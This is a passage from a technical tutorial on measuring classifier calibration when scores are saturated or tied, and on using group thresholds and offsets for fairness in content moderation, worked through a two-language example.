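For the stretched scores, the gaps at the five levels are 0.10, 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.10. Language A has the same number of posts at each level, so its ECE is the plain average, 0.19. The distortion is identical in both languages, and B's ECE is lower, at 0.17, only because more of its posts are at the lowest level, where the gap is small. A difference in ECE between groups therefore does not prove that the classifier distorts their scores differently.

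An ECE computed from confidence and accuracy can hide calibration errors. In the confidence-calibrated classifier described earlier, the errors at scores of 0.9 and 0.1 cancel, so this ECE is 0, while the ECE computed from scores is 0.1.

A low ECE does not guarantee that adjusting the threshold will be useful. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.999 in every decision and is right 97 percent of the time. Its ECE is only 0.999 − 0.97 = 0.029. Now suppose that 40 of 1,000 posts are abusive, and that the classifier flags 30 posts, 20 of them correctly. It has made 30 mistakes, so its accuracy is 97 percent, but it has missed half of the abusive posts. A developer can't lower the threshold to catch 60 percent of them, because the 970 unflagged posts all have a score of 0.001, and any threshold that flags one of them flags them all.

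#### The choice of bins

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors within a bin cancel. If the stretched scores in A all go into a single bin, the ECE falls from 0.19 to 0.04, because the scores that are too low nearly offset those that are too high. Ten bins avoid this in the example but can still hide considerable calibration error near 1. Suppose 100 posts score 0.92 and 99 of them are abusive, while another 100 score 0.998 and 93 are abusive. The scores rank the two groups in the wrong order, and each score is off by about 0.07. But in a bin from 0.9 to 1, the mean score is 0.959 and the share of abusive posts is 0.960.

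When scores are saturated, most equal-width bins are nearly empty. Equal-mass bins instead hold equal numbers of texts. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, computed ECE with ten bins of each kind for 1,248 combinations of patient group and model output. The two methods ranked the combinations almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. The ECE values differed by 0.010 on average and by up to 0.069, so a small difference in ECE between two groups may depend on the binning.

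Equal-mass bins also have problems with saturated scores. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) reports that the edges of neighbouring bins can lie so close together that they cause numerical trouble. Tied scores can cause a worse error. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) reports finding it in his own earlier results. Software forms equal-mass bins by sorting the texts by score, and many sorting routines leave tied texts in file order. If the file lists all negatives before all positives, tied texts end up in bins that contain only one class.

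Suppose every post in language A has a score of 0.44 and 44% of the posts are abusive, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. If the file lists the 560 harmless posts first, the first five of ten equal-sized bins contain only harmless posts and the last four only abusive ones. The software then calculates an ECE of 0.45, although the true value is 0. Keeping all texts with the same score in the same bin prevents this error. Biswas reported differences in calibration between demographic groups for detectors of manipulated video, but those differences disappeared once he corrected the handling of tied scores.

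#### Small samples

ECE is biased upwards in small samples because the share of positives in each bin differs from the mean score by chance, and ECE adds up the absolute differences. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates this bias for a version of ECE that squares the differences. If perfectly calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then K bins and n texts give an expected error of about K/(6n) instead of 0. With ten bins and 100 texts, that is 0.0167, equivalent to a typical difference of 0.13. With 10,000 texts, the typical difference is 0.013. A minority group with 100 texts can therefore appear ten times as badly calibrated as a majority group with 10,000, even when both groups' scores are perfectly calibrated.

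*Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) describes a case in which many calibration measures seemed significantly worse for people with dark skin than for people with light skin, but the difference came from the sizes of the two samples. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) recommends less biased estimators and uncertainty intervals for comparing groups. A simpler precaution is to draw random samples from the larger group, each the size of the smaller group, and compare their ECE with the smaller group's.

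Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, a calibration measure that doesn't use bins. It sorts the texts by score, multiplies each text's error (its label minus its score) by the error of the next text, and averages the products. The random parts of two neighbours' errors are independent, so their products average out to zero, while a miscalibration that both share leaves a positive product. They tested rankECE on four pretrained sentiment classifiers with samples of 100 to 10,000 product reviews, and compared the results with an estimate from 50,000 reviews. RankECE came closer to that estimate than the binned measure did. With ten bins, the binned measure worked well for two classifiers and inconsistently for the other two. With one bin per 20 texts, it was too high at every sample size. The basic rankECE formula assumes that no scores are tied, so saturated scores need the extended version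 that the paper also gives.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score needs no bins and can separate stretched scores from tied ones. Among texts with score s, of which a share p are positive, it equals

(s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The average of the first term over all texts is the calibration part, which is zero for calibrated scores. The average of the second is the refinement part, which depends only on how well the scores separate positives from negatives. Log loss, which training usually minimises, splits in the same way. The table gives the results for language A, including a classifier that gives every post the base rate.

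| Language A | Calibrated | Stretched | Tied | Always 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.193 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.164 | 0.208 | 0.240 | 0.246 |
| Calibration part | 0 | 0.044 | 0.058 | 0 |
| Refinement part | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.182 | 0.246 |
| Log loss | 0.50 | 1.09 | infinite | 0.69 |

Stretching the scores leaves the refinement part at 0.164 because posts at different levels still have different scores. Tying them raises it to 0.182, and no later rescaling can undo that increase.

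The split works only if several texts share each score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* notes that when every score is different, the calibration part equals the whole Brier score. Developers then have to group the scores into bins, which brings back the problems of choosing bins.

Log loss is much more sensitive to saturation. An abusive post with a stretched score of 0.00002 has a loss of 11.0, and 20 such posts in A, together with 20 harmless posts scored 0.99998, account for 40 percent of the total. The stretched scores therefore have a higher log loss than the constant score of 0.44, even though they rank posts well and the constant does not rank them at all. Their Brier score is still better than the constant's.

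A single positive text with a score of exactly 0 makes the log loss infinite, and the tied scores in A include 140 such cases. Software usually avoids this by limiting how close a score may come to 0 or 1, but the result then depends on the limit. The tied scores have a log loss of 3.3 with a limit of 10⁻⁶ and 8.3 with a limit of 10⁻¹⁵. Mislabelled texts can also dominate the result, because a correct score near 0 looks like an extreme error if the label is wrong.

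Neither measure is a good way to compare groups. With the original scores, which are calibrated in both languages, the Brier score is 0.164 in A and 0.145 in B. The classifier's AUC is slightly lower in B, but abuse is rarer there, and rarer outcomes allow lower Brier scores. Giving every post its language's base rate as a score would produce a Brier score of 0.246 in A and 0.214 in B.

### The slope and intercept

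A logistic regression of the labels on the log-odds can measure how far the scores have been stretched. It fits

log-odds of being positive = a + b × log-odds of the score,

where a is the intercept and b the slope. Calibrated scores give a = 0 and b = 1. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are not extreme enough. The stretched scores give a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of 0 in both languages, so the true log-odds are one fifth of those reported. The regression has recovered the factor of 5, which ECE could not do. Real slopes are seldom so low. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 article describes a model of coronary artery disease that had a slope of 0.63 among patients at an Austrian hospital.

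Many studies report a different intercept, which they get by fixing the slope at 1 and fitting only a. It shows whether the scores are too low on average (a above 0) or too high (a below 0). For the stretched scores, this intercept is 0.92 in A and 2.39 in B. A developer who saw only these values might conclude that B needs a larger offset than A, although the classifier has distorted the scores in both languages in exactly the same way. The developer should therefore check the slope before interpreting this intercept.

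The regression fits a straight line, so it can miss errors that follow a curve. Suppose a classifier gives 100 posts each of the scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and 20, 30, 50 and 100 of those posts, respectively, are abusive. All four scores are off by 0.1, yet the fitted slope and intercept are exactly 1 and 0, because the errors in the middle offset those at the ends. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) describes the GiViTI test, which fits a flexible polynomial instead of a straight line and draws a confidence belt to show the range of scores in which the classifier is miscalibrated.

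Scores tied at exactly 0 or 1 make the slope meaningless. Their log-odds are infinite, so software must replace them with finite values before fitting the regression, and the slope depends on those values. For the tied scores in A, the slope is 0.08 if the software keeps scores at least 10⁻⁶ away from 0 and 1, and 0.12 if it keeps them at least 10⁻⁴ away. The slope is also unreliable for a classifier that makes almost no mistakes. In *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026), one set of predictions with an AUC of about 0.995 had inflated slopes that varied widely between random splits of the data.

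### How many thresholds there are to choose from

A developer who wants to move a threshold also needs to know how many different scores the classifier gives, since texts with the same score always get the same decision. A classifier with six different scores offers only six ways to flag at least one text, and one of those is to flag everything.

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, June 2026) studied systems that accept a model's answer if its confidence is high enough and otherwise pass the case to a person. It counted the distinct score levels used by nine language models on three yes-or-no tasks, with 25 usable pairs of model and dataset. When the models stated their confidence as a number, they used between 1 and 13 levels, with a median of 6. In the median pair, 58 percent of the texts shared the most common level.

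The sharpest contrast came from GPT-4o-mini on MNLI, a dataset in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model's stated confidence took only 2 distinct values. Sun and colleagues also built a score by asking the model ten narrower questions about each pair of sentences, such as how many words they shared, and weighting the answers with a logistic regression. That score took 228 distinct values on a test set of 300 texts. Both scores ranked the texts about equally well, with an area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) of 0.963 for the stated confidence and 0.966 for the combined score. Measures of ranking would not have revealed that the stated confidence offered almost no choice of threshold.

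Sun and colleagues counted distinct confidence levels, so they treated scores of 0.1 and 0.9 as the same level. Anyone checking a moderation system that compares the score itself with a threshold should count distinct scores instead. GPT-4o-mini had four distinct scores on MNLI, which is still very few.

More levels do not guarantee a better score, so the number of levels is useful only alongside a measure of ranking. For GPT-4.1-mini on biomedical questions, the ten-question method raised the number of levels from 6 to 105 but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.953 to 0.667. Asking models to state their confidence to three decimals worsened the ranking in all six pairs tested, in one case reducing the area from 0.936 to 0.580.

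The count also doesn't show how evenly the texts are spread over the levels. In grading experiments by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, seven language models judged student answers five times each, and the confidence was the share of votes for the majority verdict. Five votes allow three levels, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, but 89.5 percent of the confidences were exactly 1. The models' average accuracy was between 69 and 79 percent, depending on the dataset and model size. The share of texts at the most common score and the shares at exactly 0 and exactly 1 are therefore worth recording.

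### When a large tie matters

Document search provides an extreme case of ties. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, Tatar and Şener (2026) describe a November 2026 test of two commercial services that return the probability that a document helps to assess a scientific claim. They paired each of 300 claims with 100 documents. OpenAI's service, running the model gpt-6-luna, returned exactly 0 for 97.5 percent of the 30,000 pairs and exactly 1 for another 0.6 percent. It used 94 different values, but 92 of them together covered fewer than 600 pairs, so a count of distinct values alone would make the scores look more fine-grained than they were.

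Many of these zeros were probably justified. Only 339 of the pairs, or 1.1 percent, were labeled relevant, and the researchers had picked the other documents at random. When they instead used the 50 documents most similar to each claim, the share of zeros fell to 78.4 percent. They did not measure calibration, so the study does not show how many zeros were too confident.

The other service, Jev, never returned exactly 0 or 1, so a check for scores at the endpoints would have found nothing wrong. But Jev returned only 96 different values for the 30,000 pairs. With the more similar documents, Jev returned 99 different values and OpenAI's service returned 101. Scores with two decimals can take 99 values between 0 and 1, or 101 including the endpoints, which suggests that both services round their scores, although Tatar and Şener draw no conclusion about the cause.

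The ties had little effect on the search results. In the first test, OpenAI's scores were tied across the boundary between fifth and sixth place for 268 of the 300 claims, but the tie included both relevant documents and others for only 12 of them. Across 100 shuffles of the tied documents, the average share of relevant documents in the top five stayed between 95.7 and 97.0 percent. A large tie among clearly irrelevant documents does no harm, because no cutoff needs to fall within it. In moderation, a tie matters if the threshold a group needs would have to fall inside it.

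The most direct way to check a proposed threshold change is therefore to count the texts with scores between the old threshold and the new one, since only their decisions will change. Lowering the threshold for language B from 0.5 to 0.2 affects 350 posts when the scores are calibrated and none when they are stretched, because no stretched score lies between 0.116 and 0.884. A count of zero means the change has no effect, while a very large count probably means the new threshold has crossed a group of texts with the same score, in which case no smaller step may be available.

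The count requires no labels, but labeling a sample of the affected texts shows how much the change would raise the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The first increase depends on how many of the affected texts are positive, and the second on how many are negative.

### Checking each group

A fairness correction changes thresholds by group, so a developer should repeat all of these checks within each group. Combined results can hide a small group whose scores are much more saturated than the rest. Van Calster and colleagues' 2024 guidance suggests separate reliability diagrams for the same reason.

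Each result also needs a confidence interval, because small groups give uncertain results. In the example, the true positive rates at a threshold of 0.5 differ by 10 percentage points. If the 1,000 posts in each language are a random sample, the 95 percent interval for this difference runs from about 3 to 17 points. With 100 posts per language, it would run from about −12 to 32 points, so the developer could not tell which language has the higher rate. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, explain how to calculate the necessary group sizes before collecting labels.

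The bootstrap gives intervals for most of the other measures. Software draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the measure. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. If the data include several texts by the same author, the software should draw authors instead of texts, since one person's texts tend to resemble each other. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues drew students in this way, keeping each student's answers together.

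The bootstrap works poorly for two of the counts. The number of distinct scores grows with the number of texts, and a bootstrap sample leaves some texts out, so its count tends to be too low. It is fairer to compare groups using equally large samples drawn from each without replacement. The bootstrap also fails when no text lies between the old and new thresholds, because every new sample contains none and the interval has no width. In that case, the upper 95 percent limit for the true share of such texts is about 3 divided by the number of texts. This limit is about 1 percent for 300 texts and 0.01 percent for 30,000.

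## How group thresholds and offsets work on calibrated scores

Most of the theory of group thresholds assumes calibrated scores, which let a developer calculate in advance how many abusive and how many harmless posts a new threshold will flag. The scores in the two-language example are perfectly calibrated, so the example shows what group thresholds and offsets achieve under this assumption.

### One threshold per group

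Hardt and colleagues correct a classifier after training with a decision rule that depends only on the score and the group. The developer needs labelled texts from each group to fit the rule, but doesn't need labels to apply it to new texts.

The method starts with a separate ROC curve for each group. The example has five scores, so each curve has five points besides the one where the classifier flags nothing:

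| Flag posts scoring at least | TPR in A | FPR in A | TPR in B | FPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40.9% | 3.6% | 29.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 | 68.2% | 17.9% | 58.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.4 | 86.4% | 39.3% | 71.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.2 | 95.5% | 67.9% | 87.1% | 47.8% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same true positive rate. If their ROC curves are continuous, setting a separate threshold for each group can always achieve this. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Thresholds alone can achieve that only where the curves cross, which may be at a poor trade-off between false alarms and missed abuse.

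At a common threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags a smaller share of abusive posts in B than in A. Lowering B's threshold to 0.35 flags another 100 posts, all with a score of 0.4, and 40 of them are abusive. B's true positive rate rises to 220 of 310, or 71.0 percent, and its false positive rate rises to 130 of 690, or 18.8 percent, compared with 17.9 percent in A. The gap in true positive rates shrinks from 10.1 percentage points to 2.8, with B's rate now higher, and the gap in false positive rates shrinks from 7.7 points to 1.0.

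The developer could have predicted these numbers from the score of 0.4, without labels. The whole table follows from the scores, since the expected number of abusive posts above any threshold is the sum of the scores of all posts above it. Labels are still needed to establish that the scores are calibrated in each language.

The score can also be used to calculate the correction's effect on errors. If a missed abusive post is as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.5, and flagging the 100 posts adds 60 false alarms to prevent 40 misses, a net increase of 20 errors. Flagging these posts would be justified only if a miss were at least 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

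Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, show that which of two models performs better can depend on whether the threshold treats scores as probabilities. They compared two models over a range of relative error costs. One ranked cases better (AUC 0.79 against 0.67) but had a worse Brier score (0.33 against 0.24). When they set the threshold equal to the probability implied by the costs, that model had the higher expected loss, 0.328 against 0.231. When they set the threshold to flag a certain share of cases, which uses only the ranking, it had the lower loss, 0.188 against 0.248. Good calibration therefore matters most when a developer derives the threshold from costs.

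### Random decisions where no threshold fits

No threshold gives B a true positive rate between 58.1 and 71.0 percent, because all 100 posts at 0.4 cross the threshold together. To match A's 68.2 percent exactly, the classifier has to flag only some of them, chosen at random. B needs 0.682 × 310 = 211.4 correctly flagged posts and already has 180, so it needs another 31.4 from the 40 abusive posts at 0.4. Flagging each post at that score with 78 percent probability achieves this on average, but also flags an average of 47 harmless posts. B's false positive rate is then 17.0 percent.

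Hardt and colleagues describe this as a random choice between two thresholds. The classifier flags every text that scores above both thresholds and none that score below both. It flags each text that scores between them with a fixed probability.

Equal opportunity does not determine which true positive rate the groups should share, so the method picks the one with the lowest total loss. If both kinds of error count equally, raising B's rate to A's adds 15.7 errors on average. Lowering A's rate to B's, by randomly leaving 37 percent of A's posts that score 0.6 unflagged, adds 14.8. An optimiser would therefore equalise the languages by catching less abuse in A. Counting a miss as 2 percent worse than a false alarm reverses this choice. A developer who finds one of the two outcomes unacceptable should rule it out instead of leaving such a close decision to the optimiser.

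Equalized odds is stricter. If A keeps its threshold of 0.5, B must match both A's true positive rate of 68.2 percent and its false positive rate of 17.9 percent. At that false positive rate, flagging a random share of B's posts scored 0.4 would catch 69.5 percent of the abusive posts, so the classifier has to perform worse in B than it could. It can do this, for example, by flagging 72 percent of B's posts scored 0.4 and 5 percent of those scored 0.2. This catches the same 31 additional abusive posts as before but flags 53 additional harmless ones instead of 47, and the six extra false alarms serve only to match A's false positive rate.

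Under equalized odds, a classifier can perform no better for any group than its ROC curve for the worst-served group allows. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a developer who wants better results has to improve the data or the model for that group.

### Shifting the score or the threshold

Adding an offset b to a group's scores has the same effect as lowering its threshold by b, because

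s + b ≥ t exactly when s ≥ t − b.

Adding 0.15 to every score in B and keeping the threshold at 0.5 therefore flags the same posts as a threshold of 0.35. Since B has no scores between 0.2 and 0.4, any offset of at least 0.1 and less than 0.3 would have the same effect.

Similarly, adding c to the log-odds of a score lowers the effective threshold on the log-odds by c. Lowering the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 takes a log-odds offset of 0.62. But offsets on the two scales are equivalent at only one threshold. If the developer later raised the common threshold to 0.8, B's effective threshold would be 0.65 with the score offset of 0.15 and 0.68 with the log-odds offset of 0.62.

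Shifted scores are no longer calibrated. Adding 0.15 to a score of 0.9 gives 1.05, which is not a probability. The log-odds offset keeps every score between 0 and 1, but it raises 0.4 to 0.55 even though 40 percent of posts with that original score are abusive. Other software that treats the shifted scores as probabilities would overestimate abuse in group B, so it is safer to store the original scores and apply the offset only when making the decision.

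### The offset that corrects for a base rate

One log-odds offset does preserve the meaning of the score. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on data with a base rate of π and then uses it where the base rate is π′. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a text x is positive:

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × π / (1 − π).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log-odds of a text are the evidence from its content plus the log-odds of the base rate. If positive texts look the same in both settings, and so do negative ones, the evidence doesn't change, and therefore

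new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π′ / (1 − π′)) − ln(π / (1 − π)).

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives an equivalent form of this correction for any number of classes. For example, a developer might train a classifier on equal numbers of abusive and harmless posts, then use it where 10 percent of posts are abusive. The correction subtracts 2.20 from the log-odds, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.5. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the correction from the score instead of the text, which shows that only the distribution of scores within each class needs to stay the same.

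The derivation assumes that the old log-odds equal the evidence plus the log-odds of the old base rate, which is true only if the scores are calibrated. If they aren't, the adjusted score will be wrong even when the offset is correct. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that overconfident classifiers need calibrating first.

Calibration matters twice if the new base rate is unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it without labels, by an iterative method:

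1. Start with the training base rate.
2. Correct every score for the current estimate of the new base rate.
3. Take the average corrected score as the next estimate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimate stops changing.

The procedure was tested on artificial data with a small neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10 percent of the test data, the procedure estimated its share at 14.7 percent. Correcting the scores with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1 percent to 93.6 percent. Using the true share would have raised it to 94.0 percent.

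Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, explain how miscalibration can distort this procedure's estimate. If 44 percent of the training texts are positive but the scores average 0.40, the estimate starts to move away from 0.44 even when the base rate has not changed. They avoid this by calibrating the scores first and using the average calibrated score as the starting base rate. In their tests on images, dividing the logits by a constant often left the average prediction for each class too high or too low. Adding a separate constant for each class removed most of this error and gave better corrections.

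#### Why this is not a fairness correction

Language B's scores are already calibrated for B, so they don't need this correction, even though B has a lower base rate than A, 31 percent against 44. The offset from A's base rate to B's is −0.56, and applying it would count the lower base rate twice. A score of 0.6 would become 0.46, the classifier would flag only the posts at 0.9, and B's true positive rate would fall from 58 to 29 percent. The offset that brought B's true positive rate close to A's was +0.62, in the opposite direction.

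This conflict is most obvious when groups differ only in their base rates. If abusive posts have the same score distribution in both groups, and harmless posts do too, any common threshold gives equal true and false positive rates. Correcting for the base rates calibrates the scores within each group but makes the error rates unequal.

Hardt and colleagues construct such a case, using a measurement X whose distribution depends on the outcome but not on the group. Their formulas imply base rates of 88 and 12 percent in the two groups, so the correct log-odds are 2X + 2 in one and 2X − 2 in the other. A common threshold on X satisfies equalized odds. To satisfy it with the correct log-odds, the developer must either remove the +2 and −2 before applying a common threshold or give each group its own threshold to cancel them. Neither fix needs random decisions, because the two groups' ROC curves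 contain the same points. The case illustrates the general conflict between calibration within groups and equal error rates.

### The best fair rule is an offset

Group thresholds are simple enough that one might expect a more elaborate method to do better. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, prove that, for statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, the best fair classifier has the form

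choose the label y with the lowest value of r(x, y) + Σ_k g(x, k) w(y, k).

Here r(x, y) is the predicted risk of giving text x the label y, usually the probability that the label is wrong. The function g(x, k) is the probability that the text belongs to group k, and w(y, k) is a weight that makes label y more or less likely to be chosen for that group. A linear program finds the weights that satisfy the fairness requirement with the fewest errors. If no correction is needed, all the weights are zero and the rule assigns the most probable label.

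With two labels, known groups and statistical parity, the formula reduces to a threshold for each group. The risk of flagging a post with score s is 1 − s, and the risk of not flagging it is s. The classifier therefore flags a post from group a when

1 − s + w(1, a) ≤ s + w(0, a), or s ≥ (1 + w(1, a) − w(0, a)) / 2.

The right-hand side is the same for every post in the group, so it is a group threshold. (Xian and Zhao print the two weights in this threshold the other way round, which does not follow from their theorem.)

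Equal opportunity compares only the abusive posts, so the relevant groups are "abusive and in A" and "abusive and in B". Whether a post is abusive is unknown when it is scored, but a calibrated score s is the probability that it is, so the offset for flagging is s times a group weight w_a. The rule flags a post when 1 − s + s·w_a ≤ s, which is again a threshold, s ≥ 1/(2 − w_a). If both kinds of error count equally, the best weights in the example are 0.333 for A and −0.473 for B, which give thresholds of 0.600 and 0.404.

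This is the solution described earlier, which catches less abuse in A. B's posts at 0.4 fall just short of the threshold. A's posts at 0.6 lie exactly on it, so flagging and not flagging have the same adjusted risk, and the classifier must flag 63 percent of them at random. The theorem assumes there are no such ties. Xian and Zhao ensure this by adding a tiny random number to each risk, which splits tied texts at random. They acknowledge that people might think it unfair for identical cases to get different decisions. A developer can avoid randomness by accepting a small difference between the groups' rates.

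With more than two classes, a single threshold no longer determines the label, so each class needs its own offset. Suppose a classifier gives a post probabilities of 0.40 for hate, 0.35 for harassment and 0.25 for neither. Each label's risk is one minus its probability, so the risks are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75, and the classifier chooses hate because it has the lowest risk. If the post's group has an offset of −0.10 for harassment, that risk falls to 0.55 and the classifier chooses harassment instead.

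The theorem gives the best possible classifier only if the scores equal the true probabilities given everything known about the text. Calibration is a weaker property, as shown by the classifier that gives every post in A a score of 0.44. If the scores are only calibrated within groups, the theorem guarantees the best rule based on the score and group alone, and a classifier with sharper scores could do better.

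*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) calculates the lowest error rate possible under statistical parity. In the two-language example, a threshold of 0.5 flags 150 more posts in A than in B. Closing this gap means flagging some of B's posts that score 0.4 or not flagging some of A's that score 0.6, and each changed decision adds 0.2 errors on average. The minimum increase is therefore 30 errors, which raises the error rate from 22.0 to 23.5 percent. In general, the minimum increase depends on the whole distribution of probabilities in each group. It can be positive even if the base rates are equal, but it is zero if the distributions are identical.

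### The case against unequal thresholds

With thresholds of 0.5 in A and 0.35 in B, the classifier flags a post with a score of 0.4 only if it is in B, although such posts are equally likely to be abusive in both languages. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to this unequal treatment and argue for estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, then applying one threshold based on the costs and benefits of the decision.

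They illustrate the harm of departing from a common threshold with data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the best threshold is a 25 percent risk. The best thresholds that equalise false positive rates are then 31 percent for black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, which contradicts its description of the threshold for white defendants as too strict and the one for black defendants as too lenient.) White defendants would go to jail at risks too low to justify it. If the victims of violent crime mostly live in the defendant's own community, black communities would suffer from the release of high-risk defendants. Both groups could be better off with the common threshold. The expanded version by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023),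 also titled *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, concludes that formal fairness constraints typically lead to policies that are worse for everyone concerned than some alternative.

This argument assumes that errors are equally harmful in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds may be right if, for example, detention does more social harm in one group than in another. The same could be true of moderation if speakers of one language had nowhere else to post. But this would justify thresholds based on the difference in harm, which would equalise error rates only by coincidence.

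Equal calibrated scores also don't always mean equal risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that bases its risk scores only on the applicant's neighbourhood. The scores can be calibrated for both black and white applicants even though the bank denies loans to creditworthy black applicants in poor areas because it ignores their incomes and credit histories. Biased labels cause a similar problem. If raters mistake harmless slang in B for abuse, scores calibrated to their labels will overstate the risk there. A lower threshold for B would flag even more of that slang, so the developer needs to check the labels before correcting the error rates.

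#### What a gap in error rates means

Corbett-Davies and Goel also question whether error rates measure fairness. These rates depend on the whole distribution of risk in a group, not just on how the classifier handles cases near the threshold. In the two-language example, the error rates at a common threshold differ only because the two languages' scores have different distributions.

A change in the mix of posts can remove a gap without changing any decisions. If speakers of A wrote another 426 harmless posts that all scored 0, A's false positive rate would fall from 17.9 to 10.1 percent, the same as B's, but the same 100 harmless posts would still be flagged.

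A higher false positive rate for a group doesn't necessarily mean that its scores are less informative. In the Florida data, black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants, but the AUC was similar for both groups, at 0.76 and 0.75 respectively. Corbett-Davies and Goel lowered the rate for black defendants by making their scores less informative. The two groups' rates became equal when the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. This result weakens the claim by Hardt and colleagues that a fairness requirement encourages developers to collect better data, since developers could also meet a requirement on false positive rates by using worse data.

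The classifier still flags harmless posts more often in A than in B, and the people who wrote those posts bear the consequences whatever the cause. A gap in error rates can therefore reflect a real burden without showing that the classifier is biased or that a lower threshold is the right remedy.

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of tests that use only scores, groups and outcomes. Such tests cannot distinguish their case of different base rates from one in which income alone determines whether people repay their loans, and income differs between groups. The joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes is the same in both cases, yet equalising the error rates removes an adjustment based on group membership in the first and introduces one in the second.

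#### What a flag means

Moderators who review flagged posts may care most about predictive parity, which requires that a flag mean the same thing in every group. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, require groups to match on both the share of flagged cases that are positive and the share of unflagged cases that are positive. They point out that even perfect calibration within groups does not guarantee this after a threshold turns scores into decisions. A threshold merges many scores into two labels, and the mix of scores behind each label differs between groups.

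| | Abusive share of flagged posts | Abusive share of unflagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| A, threshold 0.5 | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| B, threshold 0.5 | 72.0% | 17.3% |
| B, threshold 0.35 | 62.9% | 13.8% |

Lowering B's threshold to improve equal opportunity makes both differences larger. Benger and Ligett give an algorithm that finds the best decisions under predictive parity, using randomness where necessary. If A's decisions stay the same, their equations imply that the classifier should flag only 148 posts in B, 111 of them abusive, which would reduce B's true positive rate to 36 percent. Equal opportunity would instead require flagging more posts in B.

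Sending some posts to human moderators can avoid the conflict among the remaining posts. In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) choose which cases to send so that the rest have the same distribution of scores in each group. In the example, the classifier would send moderators 250 posts in each language. The remaining 750 in each language would consist of 200 posts at 0.1, 200 at 0.2, 100 at 0.4, 150 at 0.6 and 100 at 0.9. Because the scores are calibrated in both languages, a threshold of 0.5 gives both a true positive rate of 64.3 percent and a false positive rate of 14.9 percent, and 72 percent of the flagged posts in each language are abusive.

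However, the deferred posts include 100 in A with a score of 0.9 and 200 in B with a score of 0.1. These are not doubtful cases, and the classifier could have decided them with the fewest mistakes. Canetti and colleagues also warn that equal rates among the automatic decisions do not make the whole process fair, because the moderators' errors count too.

#### When the developer cannot use the group

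To use group thresholds, an organisation must know which group each text belongs to and be allowed to act on that information. Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote in 2018 that US courts required a strong justification for government decisions based on race or gender. The rules for private organisations depended more on statutes, such as those on employment and housing. Setting a threshold by the language of a post may therefore raise different legal questions from setting it by the author's race.

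In the Florida data, fewer than 50 percent of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men. Using one threshold for both sexes therefore treats women more harshly than men of equal risk. Calibrating the scores separately for each sex would solve this problem, but it requires using the defendant's sex. A strict ban on using group membership can thus prevent developers from calibrating scores within groups as well as from setting group thresholds.

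The developer often doesn't know which group a text belongs to. A platform can detect the language of a post but may have no record of whether its author is a native speaker. In that case, Xian and Zhao's rule for statistical parity averages the group thresholds, weighting each by the probability that the text belongs to that group. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.35 and a text has a 70 percent chance of belonging to the first group, its threshold is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.455. The group probabilities come from a second classifier, which must also be calibrated.

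## What the same corrections do on saturated scores

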